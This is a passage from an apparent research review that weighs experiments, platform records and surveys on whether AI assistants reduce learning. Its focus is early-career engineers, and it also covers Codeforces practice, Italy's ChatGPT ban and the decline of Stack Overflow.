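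Bergh and Vassar, who also compared ChatGPT with Google, found the opposite. Their ChatGPT users finished much sooner, whereas both of Contractor and Reyes's groups worked for about 33 minutes. The work that the assistant took over also differed. Students with access to AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, and their test covered the topic rather than essay writing. In the Trio experiment, developers could hand over the coding and debugging that the quiz then tested.

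The students with AI were also 12.6 percentage points more likely to cheat during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to a third of the first gain.

Students chose how to use ChatGPT. About half of the users mainly asked for explanations or other support, and about a third mainly had it do the work. The table shows each group's lead over the students without AI, in standard deviations.

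| Use of ChatGPT | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, same day | Essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly as support | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Mostly to do the work | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

The essays were excellent when students had ChatGPT, but the advantage was gone a week later when they wrote alone. One would expect quality to drop because part of the first essay was ChatGPT's own writing, although the pattern also looks like delegation. The test scores differ much less. Both groups kept roughly 60% of their advantage. With perhaps 35 students in one group and 23 in the other, the gap between 0.29 and 0.19 could easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that access to AI helped on average, but it only weakly supports explanation-seeking use as the reason.

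Some programming trials found no loss. Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested novice programmers in 2023 and found no significant loss of retention. Contractor and Reyes put the estimate at 0.41 standard deviations in favour of AI on a test of modifying code a week later. The result is now mostly of historical interest because the code generator is several generations old, but it shows that a loss was not inevitable.

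*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that pooled many studies and found that generative AI made people more productive at coding while they used it but had no significant effect on learning. According to the paper, the gains during a session didn't carry over to tests without help.

Across 13 randomised experiments in various subjects, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. They note that losses often came from trials in which AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from trials in which it acted as a coach. Two smaller studies fit this pattern. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people practising mathematics, in which those who got ChatGPT's help improved by 17% and those who got no help improved by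 1.85%. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, Vanzo (2025) describes a trial that replaced ordinary homework with GPT-4 sessions in four high-school classes. The students learned no less, and one group learned significantly more.

### Doing worse when the help disappears

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 adults for three online experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others without an assistant. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so a user could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more questions to answer alone.

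| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, original design | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their original design. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but AI users could reach three by copying the assistant's answers. As a result, they dropped 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, which probably left more weak participants among the AI users. In the second experiment, they tested everyone on easy fractions before the assistant appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The smaller figure, which equals an effect size of 0.20, is more trustworthy.

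The researchers interpret skipping as a lack of persistence, because wrong answers weren't penalised and pay didn't depend on performance. This is reasonable, but someone who doesn't know how to divide fractions also has more reason to skip the question. People who let the assistant solve the practice problems would skip more questions simply because they had practised less. In the improved fractions experiment, the difference in skipping could also have been due to chance.

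At the end of that experiment, the AI users said how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The remaining AI users said they hadn't used the assistant at all, so they practised in much the same way as the control group, yet they solved 89%. That gap must come mostly from the kind of people who ignored the assistant. The kind of people who asked for hints may also have affected their score, so it is weak evidence that asking for hints is harmless. The groups had scored about the same on the test beforehand, but it had only three easy questions, which isn't enough to measure who is good at fractions.

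Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the price of help. They had 124 adults use five clues to put six objects in the right order, first alone, then for 20 minutes with help available to two of the three groups, then alone again. The help came from a simple program, not a language model, and each request revealed the correct position of one object. A request cost 0.1 points (1.5 cents) in one group and 0.18 points (2.7 cents) in the other.

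People made 6.7 requests on average at the lower price and 3.3 at the higher one. From the first phase to the last, the group without help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66, and the group with cheap help by 1.32. This order fits the idea that help displaced practice, but the evidence is weak. The researchers used one-sided tests and accepted results at the 10% level. Ordinary two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.14 for the difference in requests and about 0.20 for the difference in improvement between cheap help and no help. The evidence on speed was clearer. In the last phase, people who had had cheap help were as accurate as the others but took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had no help.

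Wu and colleagues also measured how long people worked before asking for help. Those who worked alone longer improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement once the analysis accounted for initial ability. An engineer could ask an assistant ten questions a day and still do most of the thinking. But participants chose how long to try alone, and those who enjoyed logic puzzles may have both tried longer and improved faster.

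### Hints instead of answers

Researchers can get around this problem by randomly assigning the kind of help. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did so with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, students practised, and then they took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their notes and textbook, or to also use either a plain chatbot or an AI tutor, both running on GPT-4.

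The tutor's instructions contained the correct solution to each problem and the teachers' advice on common mistakes. They told the model to give hints and not the answer. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the estimates behind these scores:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
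| Tutor that gives hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students with the plain chatbot did much better in practice than the control group but scored 17% lower in the exam, a loss of about 0.19 standard deviations. The tutor removed nearly all of that loss. But students with the tutor got more than twice as many marks in practice as the control group and learned no more, so good practice scores were misleading even with a well-designed tool. They also wrongly thought they had done better in the exam, while students with the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had done worse.

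Besides giving hints, the tutor had the right answers, which the plain chatbot lacked. When the researchers asked the chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was correct only 51% of the time. Students who used it might therefore have done badly in the exam because they had learned wrong methods. To check, Bastani and colleagues matched each exam problem with the similar one that students had practised. If wrong methods were the cause, students should have done worst on problems for which the chatbot's reasoning was often faulty, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the researchers conclude that students used the chatbot as a crutch. Their data partly support this but don't settle it. The chatbot's arithmetic mistakes may have done some harm, and the estimated loss for problems that it always got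 right was only 3.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Why the students did worse affects how the result applies today, because current models make few mistakes in school mathematics. If the chatbot's errors were the cause, the problem has mostly gone away, but if students did worse because they skipped the work, a chatbot that is always right could make the problem worse.

Commercial products now offer something similar. Maier and colleagues list ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode, which all emphasise guiding questions. They also cite research showing that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, and that people get around the restrictions when an ordinary assistant is available. The experiment in Turkey makes such modes plausible but doesn't test them. Its students couldn't switch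 to another chatbot, and their teachers had supplied a solution to every problem, whereas a junior engineer's ticket rarely comes with a solution.

### Copy and paste

In a laboratory experiment in Germany, reported in *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) gave students 45 minutes to work through an introduction to Python, which most of them had never used. The course had 24 short parts, each with an explanation, an example and an exercise. Some students, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant running GPT-3.5. The others had the course and a code editor but no web search. Everyone took a 20-question test beforehand and a similar one afterwards, both without AI, and earned one euro for each question they solved in the second.

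In the first experiment, with 107 students, those with AI improved by 5.4 questions and those without by 4.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then realised that the laboratory's software had blocked copying and pasting, so students who wanted a solution had to type the exercise into the chat and then type the code back into the editor. Three weeks later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 69 new students and allowed copying and pasting. Students with AI improved by 5.0 questions and those without by 4.2, which again was not a significant difference.

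But the students used the assistant differently with copy and paste. Messages rose from 4.5 to 7.7 per person, and nearly all the increase came from requests for solutions. Requests for explanations stayed about the same. Students sent 42% of their requests for a solution without having tried the exercise.

Lehmann and colleagues split learning into how many topics students covered and how well they understood each one. Among students with AI, being able to copy and paste had two opposing effects:

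- They completed 1.73 more exercises. Each extra exercise went with about 0.67 more correct answers in the test, a gain of 1.16.
- They solved 1.41 fewer test questions than students who had completed the same number of exercises without copy and paste.

As in the earlier toy model, students who delegated more did more tasks but learned less from each. Here the two roughly cancelled out: the net effect was 1.16 − 1.41 = −0.25 questions, which is indistinguishable from zero.

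Students who asked for more explanations understood each topic better. Among students who had covered the same number of exercises, each additional request was associated with a test score about a quarter of a question higher. But students who asked for more explanations did no better overall, possibly because asking took time and they covered less.

These results are weaker evidence than a fully randomised comparison but stronger than a comparison of groups that students chose for themselves, because chance decided who had AI within each experiment but not who took part in which one. The groups without AI performed about the same in both experiments, so the students were probably similar. The split between coverage and understanding is less certain, because the analysis compares students who made equal progress, and AI itself changed how much progress they made. Adjusting for time in Bergh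 and Vassar's experiment has the same problem. The results for explanations depend entirely on who chose to ask for them.

The averages also hid a difference between stronger and weaker students. Access to AI added about 2.6 correct answers on the final test for students who had scored above the median on the first. For the rest, it added almost nothing, and they understood less of what they covered. Contractor and Reyes found something similar at Middlebury, where students in the lowest quarter by grades or admission test scores gained almost nothing. A junior engineer who is new to a library is in the same position as the weaker students, at least for that library.

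Lehmann and colleagues also followed 113 graduate students through weekly Python assignments at a Dutch university in 2023. The researchers couldn't see who used ChatGPT, so they measured how closely each answer resembled ChatGPT's code for the same question. Students whose earlier answers looked more like ChatGPT's got lower grades on later ones.

Struggling students might have used ChatGPT more, so the researchers made use of its outages, when students had to work without it whatever their ability. On this analysis, submitting an answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered the grade on each later question by 6 points out of 100. That can't hold for long runs of copied answers, because ten of them would lower later grades by 60 points, and the average grade was 95. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size. The method also detects only students who had ChatGPT write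 their answers. A student who asked for an explanation and then wrote their own code would look like someone who hadn't used ChatGPT.

### Feedback on how people use the assistant

Maier and colleagues let people ask an AI assistant for the full answer and tried to change how often they did. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test alone. The assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for more. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five groups: no AI, the assistant by itself, or the assistant with feedback, rewards or both.

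The feedback after each problem described how the person had just used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding next time. It didn't include advice on how much help to ask for. In the reward groups, a correct answer earned 10 points if the person had used no AI or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points weren't worth any money.

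| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the test alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Rewards | 15% | 58% |
| Feedback and rewards | 10% | 64% |

Feedback raised test scores by 5 to 6 percentage points, or about a third of a question, averaged over the two groups that received it. It also cut the odds of asking for a full answer by about half. The evidence is borderline. The researchers had predicted the direction and used one-sided tests, which gave p-values of 0.026 and 0.030, but the usual 95% interval for test scores narrowly includes no effect. People who got feedback were just as likely to ask for a full answer at least once, but less likely to do it again on the next problem: 56% repeated the request, compared with 70% of those without feedback.

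The rewards didn't improve test scores. People who could earn them used the assistant less overall, and may have asked for less guidance even though they lost no points for asking. If managers count AI requests to discourage delegation, juniors could respond by asking fewer of the questions that help them learn.

With feedback, people did about as well as those who had practised without AI, but no better. The tutor in Turkey had the same result. Both trials show how to avoid a loss in learning, but not that a hint or a reminder makes practising with an assistant better than practising alone.

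The group with the assistant alone scored only 3 points below the group without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues had found a clearer loss with similar fraction problems. Maier and colleagues suggest that the assistant's default explains why the results differ. In their experiment, fewer than 40% of people who had only the assistant ever requested a full answer, while 61% of Liu and colleagues' AI users said they had mainly used it to get answers. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments had different participants and models, but it fits what happened when Lehmann and colleagues' students could copy and paste.

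Another option is to have people do the work first and let AI assess it. Fan describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, far more than in any of the trials above. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues randomised the kind of AI feedback students received. Those given specific directions had nearly three times the odds of revising their work as those given only questions to reflect on, and a mixture of the two worked best. The trial measured revision, not later skill, but it shows that people can fail to act on questions when they have to do all the thinking themselves. For an engineer, the nearest equivalent would be to write the code and then ask an assistant to review it and include some concrete suggestions.

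### How far the results carry to software work

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant differences between disciplines, types of task, lengths of study or versions of the model. This isn't strong evidence that results from essays or mathematics apply equally to programming, especially when studies within the same discipline also differ in the kind of help they offered and the test they used.

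The finding that best transfers to engineers is probably that people ask for finished answers more often when they are easier to get. Students learning Python did this, and logic puzzles provide weaker evidence for it. Coding agents remove even the effort of copying and pasting, so engineers may delegate more with them than students did with a chat window. The findings about harm to learning are harder to apply to engineers. In the fraction experiments, people practised exactly the procedure they would need in the test, so each answer they took from the assistant removed useful practice. An engineer's ticket mixes useful practice with chores, and handing over the chores may free time for reading, as it seems to have done for the students at Middlebury.

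Engineers also get feedback from running their code. If the encoding fix is wrong, pandas may stop with an error, and the engineer has to rethink the problem or at least ask again. In the fraction experiments, people who got an answer wrong saw the correct solution immediately. That makes practising alone more effective than it often is at work, where a junior without help can stay stuck for hours. These experiments may therefore overstate what an engineer would gain by giving up AI.

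None of the larger trials here shows whether an engineer learns less from an assistant's solution than from the top answer on Stack Overflow. The trials by Liu and colleagues and by Maier and colleagues compared AI with practising without help, Bastani and colleagues compared it with a textbook and notes, and Lehmann and colleagues with a self-contained course. Only the Middlebury trial gave the control group a search engine, and there the AI group learned more. But its students were reading about blockchain or gene editing, not looking for code to paste.

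Most of the trials were also short. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after a session of about 15 minutes and don't know whether the effect lasts for even a few hours. Fan cites a longer trial by Barcaui with 120 students, in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied in traditional ways. A working paper about school mathematics used data from 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. It found that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and did worse on later supervised tests but better on unsupervised ones. FutureEd's *From the Field* notes that this study doesn't settle how much AI use harmed learning, because other things changed in schools over the same years.

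Students and engineers also have different reasons to ask for help. Lehmann and colleagues paid students for what they could do without AI, and the exam in Turkey counted towards students' grades, but many still asked for solutions. A junior engineer gets paid for finished work and may never face a test without AI, so is probably more tempted to delegate. Nobody in these trials had to choose, with a colleague waiting for the code, between a tutor that gives hints and an assistant that gives answers.

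## Long-run records of programmers' practice

Most of the experiments so far lasted less than two hours, whereas public records of programmers' work can cover years. But nobody assigned the people in these records to use AI or go without it. The records also show only what people produced, so researchers have to infer how they worked and what they learned.

The results are mixed. Competitive programmers whose practice looked AI-assisted improved slightly less than others, except among those who had reached contests that forbid AI. When ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks, open-source developers there took up fewer new programming languages.

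### Inferring AI use on Codeforces

Codeforces is a website where people solve programming puzzles and compete in timed contests. Yao followed 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025. The site logs every program they submit but not the tools they used, so Yao looked for three habits in their practice:

- solving more problems on the first attempt
- needing fewer attempts per solved problem
- making fewer quick retries, meaning a new attempt within 30 minutes of a wrong one

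Programmers working alone usually submit a program, see it fail, find the bug and try again. Those who submit an AI's solution often succeed at once, but if it fails, they may be slow to debug code they didn't write. Yao combined the three habits into a single score for AI-style practice.

Before ChatGPT, higher-rated users needed slightly more attempts than lower-rated users, apparently because they chose harder problems, so the score is not just a measure of skill. However, people who practise on easy problems will also look AI-assisted, and they may improve less because the problems are easy. Yao's main comparison adjusts for users' earlier ratings but not for the difficulty of their practice problems.

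The timing doesn't clearly point to AI as the cause either. After ChatGPT's release, people who had begun competing since GitHub Copilot's launch in June 2021 moved further towards AI-style practice than those who had begun between 2015 and 2018. Their share of problems solved on the first attempt rose by 5.9 percentage points more. But people who began between 2019 and Copilot's launch had practised in much the same way as the newest group at the same stage of their careers. The gap between the newest group and the 2015–2018 group was also widest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to supply a correct answer. Yao therefore doesn't claim that AI caused the change in practice.

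### Finalists and other users

Codeforces rates contestants by how well they do against others, much as in chess. Yao compared changes in these ratings for two groups. The first had reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students. Both finals are supervised and held without AI.

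Yao matched ICPC finalists to Codeforces accounts through the usernames on their public profiles, and IOI finalists by name and country. After leaving out 1,374 accounts with uncertain matches, Yao had 2,480 finalists. The other 7,939 users had reached a rating of at least 1,400 but didn't appear on either contest's lists of finalists.

The table covers the 6,690 users who stayed active after ChatGPT's release. It shows how many more or fewer rating points users gained when their score for AI-style practice was one standard deviation higher, with 95% margins of error. The figures are Yao's estimates, converted using the spread of scores across all these users.

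| First rated contest | Finalists | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | −4 ± 17 | −6 ± 10 |
| 2019 to Copilot's launch | 0 ± 15 | −16 ± 9 |
| After Copilot's launch, to 2024 | +20 ± 51 | −34 ± 17 |
| All | −4 ± 13 | −18 ± 7 |

The 18-point loss among other users is small, about 6% of the average gain of 300 points. By the usual chess rating formula, an 18-point lead raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. The difference between finalists and other users is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the margin of error for finalists includes a loss of almost 18 points.

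Yao's explanation is that people who delegate to AI rarely get through qualifying rounds that forbid it, so most of the finalists are people who kept practising. Among people who began before 2019, finalists and other users had similar results. This fits the explanation, because qualifying rounds held before AI couldn't have filtered out people who delegated to it.

This explains who is in each group, but not how they came to practise differently. Finalists may be people who would do the work themselves anyway, or they may have done it because they expected a contest without AI. Yao's data can't separate these explanations. This matters to employers because planning a test without AI would change how juniors practise only if people respond to such tests.

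Several of Yao's checks support the result, which barely changes after matching users on earlier rating and starting period. But 43% of finalists stopped practising regularly enough to meet the activity requirement, compared with 34% of other users. Under the worst-case assumption about these dropouts, the gap between the groups shrinks from 14.5 points to about half a point. With the loosest activity requirement, AI-style practice predicted smaller gains among finalists too. Yao calls the difference between the groups suggestive.

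Yao also measured how much each user's own practice had changed since before ChatGPT, and the result makes it harder to blame AI for the smaller gains. Among other users, those who had moved further towards AI-style practice did not gain less. Yao's model predicts no particular direction for this comparison, because some of these users delegate to AI and others practise alongside it. But the comparison that found smaller gains included the same mixture of users.

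The conclusion that AI slowed these users' learning depends on four assumptions: the score measures AI use, users with equal earlier ratings would otherwise have improved equally, dropouts didn't distort the comparison, and ratings reflect what people can do alone. The last is doubtful, because Codeforces had no rule against AI in contests until September 2024 and doesn't enforce the one it has. Ratings are also relative, so they wouldn't fall if everyone learned less.

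### Performance in contests without AI

The ICPC finals are a better measure of unassisted performance. Yao studied 444 contestants from the 2023 to 2025 finals and measured how far each one's practice had shifted towards the AI style before the contest. Among the 67 who began competing after Copilot's launch, each additional standard deviation of shift was associated with their team solving about 0.12 more problems, compared with an average of 4.8 (p = 0.055). Yao found no such association among those who began before 2019, and the difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.028).

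The result stayed positive when Yao left out any one team, but a more conservative statistical method raised the p-value for the difference from 0.028 to 0.18. Including less active users also weakened the result. Each team's three members share one score, so a member's good score may be due to a teammate. The IOI results were in the same direction but too imprecise to add much evidence.

Everyone in this comparison had also qualified for the finals, so it may leave out people whose skills suffered from similar changes in practice. The result shows that some very good programmers can practise in an AI-like way and still do well without AI, but not that a typical junior would benefit from copying them.

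Yao also describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues that avoids this selection problem, though it studied patent lawyers instead of programmers. AI improved the lawyers' drafts while they were using it. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of their scores were either poor or good. This fits the idea that AI helps some beginners learn while replacing practice for others.

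### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over data privacy, and access returned on 28 April. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used the ban to study 88,022 developers on GitHub in Italy, France and Portugal. They compared changes in Italian developers' activity over 16 weeks with changes among similar developers in the other two countries.

Evidence from the Italian ban comes closer to the choice between AI and older ways of finding answers than the Codeforces records do, because developers could still use search engines, documentation and Stack Overflow during the ban. Some may also have used GitHub Copilot or got round the ban with a VPN, which would make the measured effect smaller.

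Bonabi and colleagues measured skill acquisition by counting the programming languages that appeared in a developer's public projects for the first time. During the ban, this count fell by 8.4% in Italy relative to the other countries. The result is significant only at the 10% level, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from a 17% fall to a 1% rise. The fall was not significant in any single week of the four-week ban.

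The effect also differed by experience, measured by how long people had been on GitHub:

| Time on GitHub | Change in new languages | Change in code activity |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | +5%, could be chance | −15% |
| Middle half | −15% | −5%, could be chance |
| Longest quarter | −11%, could be chance | 0% |

The newest users produced less without ChatGPT, but the number of new languages they took up did not clearly change. The middle group took up fewer new languages. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that developers in this group knew enough to use ChatGPT well but still had plenty to learn. But time on GitHub is only a rough measure of experience, since a senior engineer may have opened an account recently.

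Bonabi and colleagues also describe a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, who compared the four days before the ban with the four days after it began. There, less experienced users produced more and better work without ChatGPT. The two studies may disagree because four days is too short to show how people adapt, but the disagreement is a reason for caution.

For the middle group, the size of the fall depended on the type of language:

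| Type of language | Examples | Change during the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | Solidity, Swift | −65% |
| Systems programming | C, Rust | −50% |
| Web development | JavaScript, CSS | −31% |
| Configuration | Dockerfile, Makefile | −13%, could be chance |
| General-purpose | Python, Java | +20%, could be chance |

There were also no clear effects for scientific languages or for languages used to format documents. Bonabi and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT helps most with languages that are complex, change quickly or have scattered documentation and small communities. This is plausible, since developers have fewer alternatives to an assistant when good pages are scarce. But the researchers didn't measure the quality of documentation, and web languages have plenty of documentation. They attribute the fall for web languages to the difficulty of combining several languages in one project.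 When they repeated the analysis with developers of all experience levels, only the fall for specialised languages remained clear, at about 30%.

Attributing these changes to the ban assumes that Italian developers would otherwise have followed the same trend as those in France and Portugal. Bonabi and colleagues found no significant differences in the weeks before the ban, which supports this assumption, although the weekly estimates were imprecise. It also assumes that the ban reduced AI use and that no other event in Italy affected what developers did.

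### Using a language and knowing it

Even if the ban caused the fall, developers may not have learned less. Bonabi and colleagues counted a language as a new skill as soon as it appeared in someone's project, and their list includes Dockerfiles, short files that tell a computer how to set up a program. A developer could paste in a ten-line Dockerfile from ChatGPT and be credited with a new skill without being able to explain any of it. During the ban, the same developer might have left the file out, which would lower the count without any loss of learning.

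Trying a new language can still be the start of learning it. Developers who write their first Rust program with ChatGPT may write the next one themselves. To show that they can, researchers would have to test them later without AI, or at least see whether they could fix an unfamiliar bug in the language. Researchers can't tell from code on GitHub who wrote it or whether the developer understood it.

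Records can also miss learning. An engineer who asks an assistant about encodings for an hour and then changes one line leaves almost no trace, and much professional work never appears in public. *Coding Alone?* reports that the link between individual developers' output and their participation in public reviews and comments on GitHub has weakened. If more learning now happens in private chats, falling public activity will make developers seem to learn less than they do.

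### The decline of Stack Overflow

Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives the number of new questions from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, ChatGPT's release | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

That is a fall of 99% since ChatGPT's release. Published counts for recent months differ somewhat. For example, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 3,314 for December 2025, but it shows the same steep fall. The database leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had longer to be deleted, so the true fall is probably slightly larger.

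AI can't explain all of the decline in Stack Overflow questions, because the number had already fallen by nearly half between the peak and ChatGPT's release. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg also points to a 2023 strike by the site's moderators and to changes in the site's rules on AI content.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow by comparing the site with similar ones where the effect should have been smaller. An earlier version, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), compared it with Russian and Chinese programming sites and two mathematics sites. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months, and the researchers attributed an average fall of 15.6% to ChatGPT. This is a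 causal estimate only if Stack Overflow would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other sites. It also covers only the first months after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how much of the later collapse AI caused.

### Which questions disappeared

One reply is that Stack Overflow mostly lost questions it didn't need. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Sharma and Li, who found that questions on existing combinations of topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release, while questions on new combinations rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. In *Engagement or entanglement?*, Sanatizadeh, Lu and colleagues likewise found that a large question-and-answer site had fewer posts, but its questions were better and more complex.

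Readers probably lose little when people stop posting questions that the site has already answered. But the evidence on quality is mixed. ELTE KRTK, a research institute summarising del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' work, reports that both good and bad posts disappeared. The rise in new kinds of questions can't have lasted, because it added more questions per month than the whole site received in September 2026.

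*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80% below its earlier trend. Basic questions had fallen from about 33% to 7% of all Python questions, while advanced ones had risen from 15% to 54%.

Advanced questions became a larger share of the total, but their number may have fallen. If the Python shares applied to all 30 languages, then for every 100 questions expected from the earlier trend, there would be only about 20. Basic questions would have fallen from 33 to 1, and advanced questions from 15 to 11.

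### What this means for learners

Juniors have fewer chances to learn by answering when fewer questions are asked. To answer well, they have to work out a solution, explain it and respond to objections. This should help them for the same reason that producing an answer helps people remember it. At September's rate, Stack Overflow gets about 32 new questions a day. If 7% are still basic, only about two a day would suit a beginner.

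None of these studies tested whether answering questions makes people better programmers, although Yao cites research by Singh and colleagues in which open-source developers learned most from their peers. AI may also help people answer. According to Yao's summary, *Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users' Voluntary Knowledge Contribution* (Shan and Qiu, 2026) found that access to ChatGPT led Stack Overflow users to give more answers, though shorter ones. The site's total can still fall when some people answer more often, and *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found 22% fewer answers after ChatGPT's release.

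People who stopped asking in public also lost some practice at describing a problem and cutting it down to the relevant code. They may get similar practice by writing careful questions to an assistant, but they can also paste in the error or let an agent find it. A fall in posts means people are learning less only if they learned more from posting than from what they do instead.

Engineers who avoid AI still have the Stack Overflow archive, which PPC Land puts at roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes a company executive who says critics mistake a change in how people access knowledge for the loss of that knowledge. That reply is fair for old problems, since the engineer with the encoding error can still find the answer and the warning beneath it.

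An engineer learning a library released in 2026 will find much less about it on Stack Overflow than about older libraries. Fewer contributors will probably also mean fewer corrections to old answers. In future experiments, AI assistants may therefore compare better with Stack Overflow even if they become no better at teaching, because the site will have fewer useful answers about current tools.

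## What early-career engineers say about how they learn

Surveys and interviews can show what engineers look up first and why, which code on GitHub can't. In these studies, many early-career engineers report that AI is one of the first places they look for answers, and some think it teaches them less than searching did. None of the researchers tested these engineers' skills, so the accounts are better evidence of habits than of learning. The engineers were also comparing AI informally with what they remembered or had heard about working without it.

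### Where people look first

Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports a February survey of almost 900 of the site's users, which the company designed with OpenAI. It splits two of the answers by experience:

| | Early-career | Mid-career | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work every day | 68% | 59% | 56% |
| Turn to AI first when learning | 36% | 39% | 29% |

Early-career developers were the most likely to use AI every day, but most of them did not turn to it first when they wanted to learn something. Experienced developers were about as likely to start with technical documentation (30%) as with AI.

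Only 1% of respondents used AI alone, while 58% used both AI and technical documentation, and 50% used both AI and Stack Overflow. People who use two sources don't necessarily use both on the same problem, but an engineer who checks an assistant's explanation of encodings in the pandas documentation is working much like a careful searcher.

Stack Overflow's *Are you learning with AI* (2026) found that 64% of respondents used AI to learn, up from 44% in 2025 and 37% in 2024. The true rise may be smaller, because the earlier figures come from general annual surveys. The invitation to the 2026 survey stated its topic, so people who learned with AI had more reason to respond.

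People also reported using fewer learning resources. About 49% used eight or more in 2024, compared with 9% in 2025 and 7% in 2026. AI can't be the whole explanation, because the number also fell among people who didn't use AI to learn. Stack Overflow had to regroup the answer options to compare the years, which may account for some of the drop.

Stack Overflow's much larger annual survey came out in October. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents searched online for answers and 70% asked AI. It also reports that 64% visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions, while 16% visited more often to check where an AI answer came from. These figures cover all levels of experience. People who searched online may also have seen AI answers, because a search engine may show an AI summary above its results.

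Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow's annual survey isn't a random sample. The company promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users of the site are more likely to take part. The survey therefore probably overstates how much developers in general still use Stack Overflow.

### What 75 early-career engineers use AI for

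*Understanding LLM Usage Among Early-Career Software Engineers in Practice* (Alencar, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people with at most two years of professional experience, recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. After removing people who were too senior, failed attention checks or gave nonsensical answers, the researchers had 75 responses from more than 20 countries.

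Of the 75, 58 (77%) used AI models daily or almost daily at work. This doesn't mean that 77% of all junior engineers do, because the researchers accepted only people who already used AI in their jobs. The respondents described their use in their own words, and the researchers sorted the descriptions:

| Main use | People |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 21 |
| Testing | 12 |
| Debugging | 10 |
| Solving problems and checking their reasoning | 8 |
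| Documentation, explanations and learning | 7 |
| Other, such as refactoring and automation | 17 |

In response to a separate question, people described the steps they followed when they used a model to complete a task. Thirty-five said they gave detailed instructions and then reviewed or tested the output. Fifteen mainly wanted a quick result for a specific task. Only three said they used AI mostly to learn or understand.

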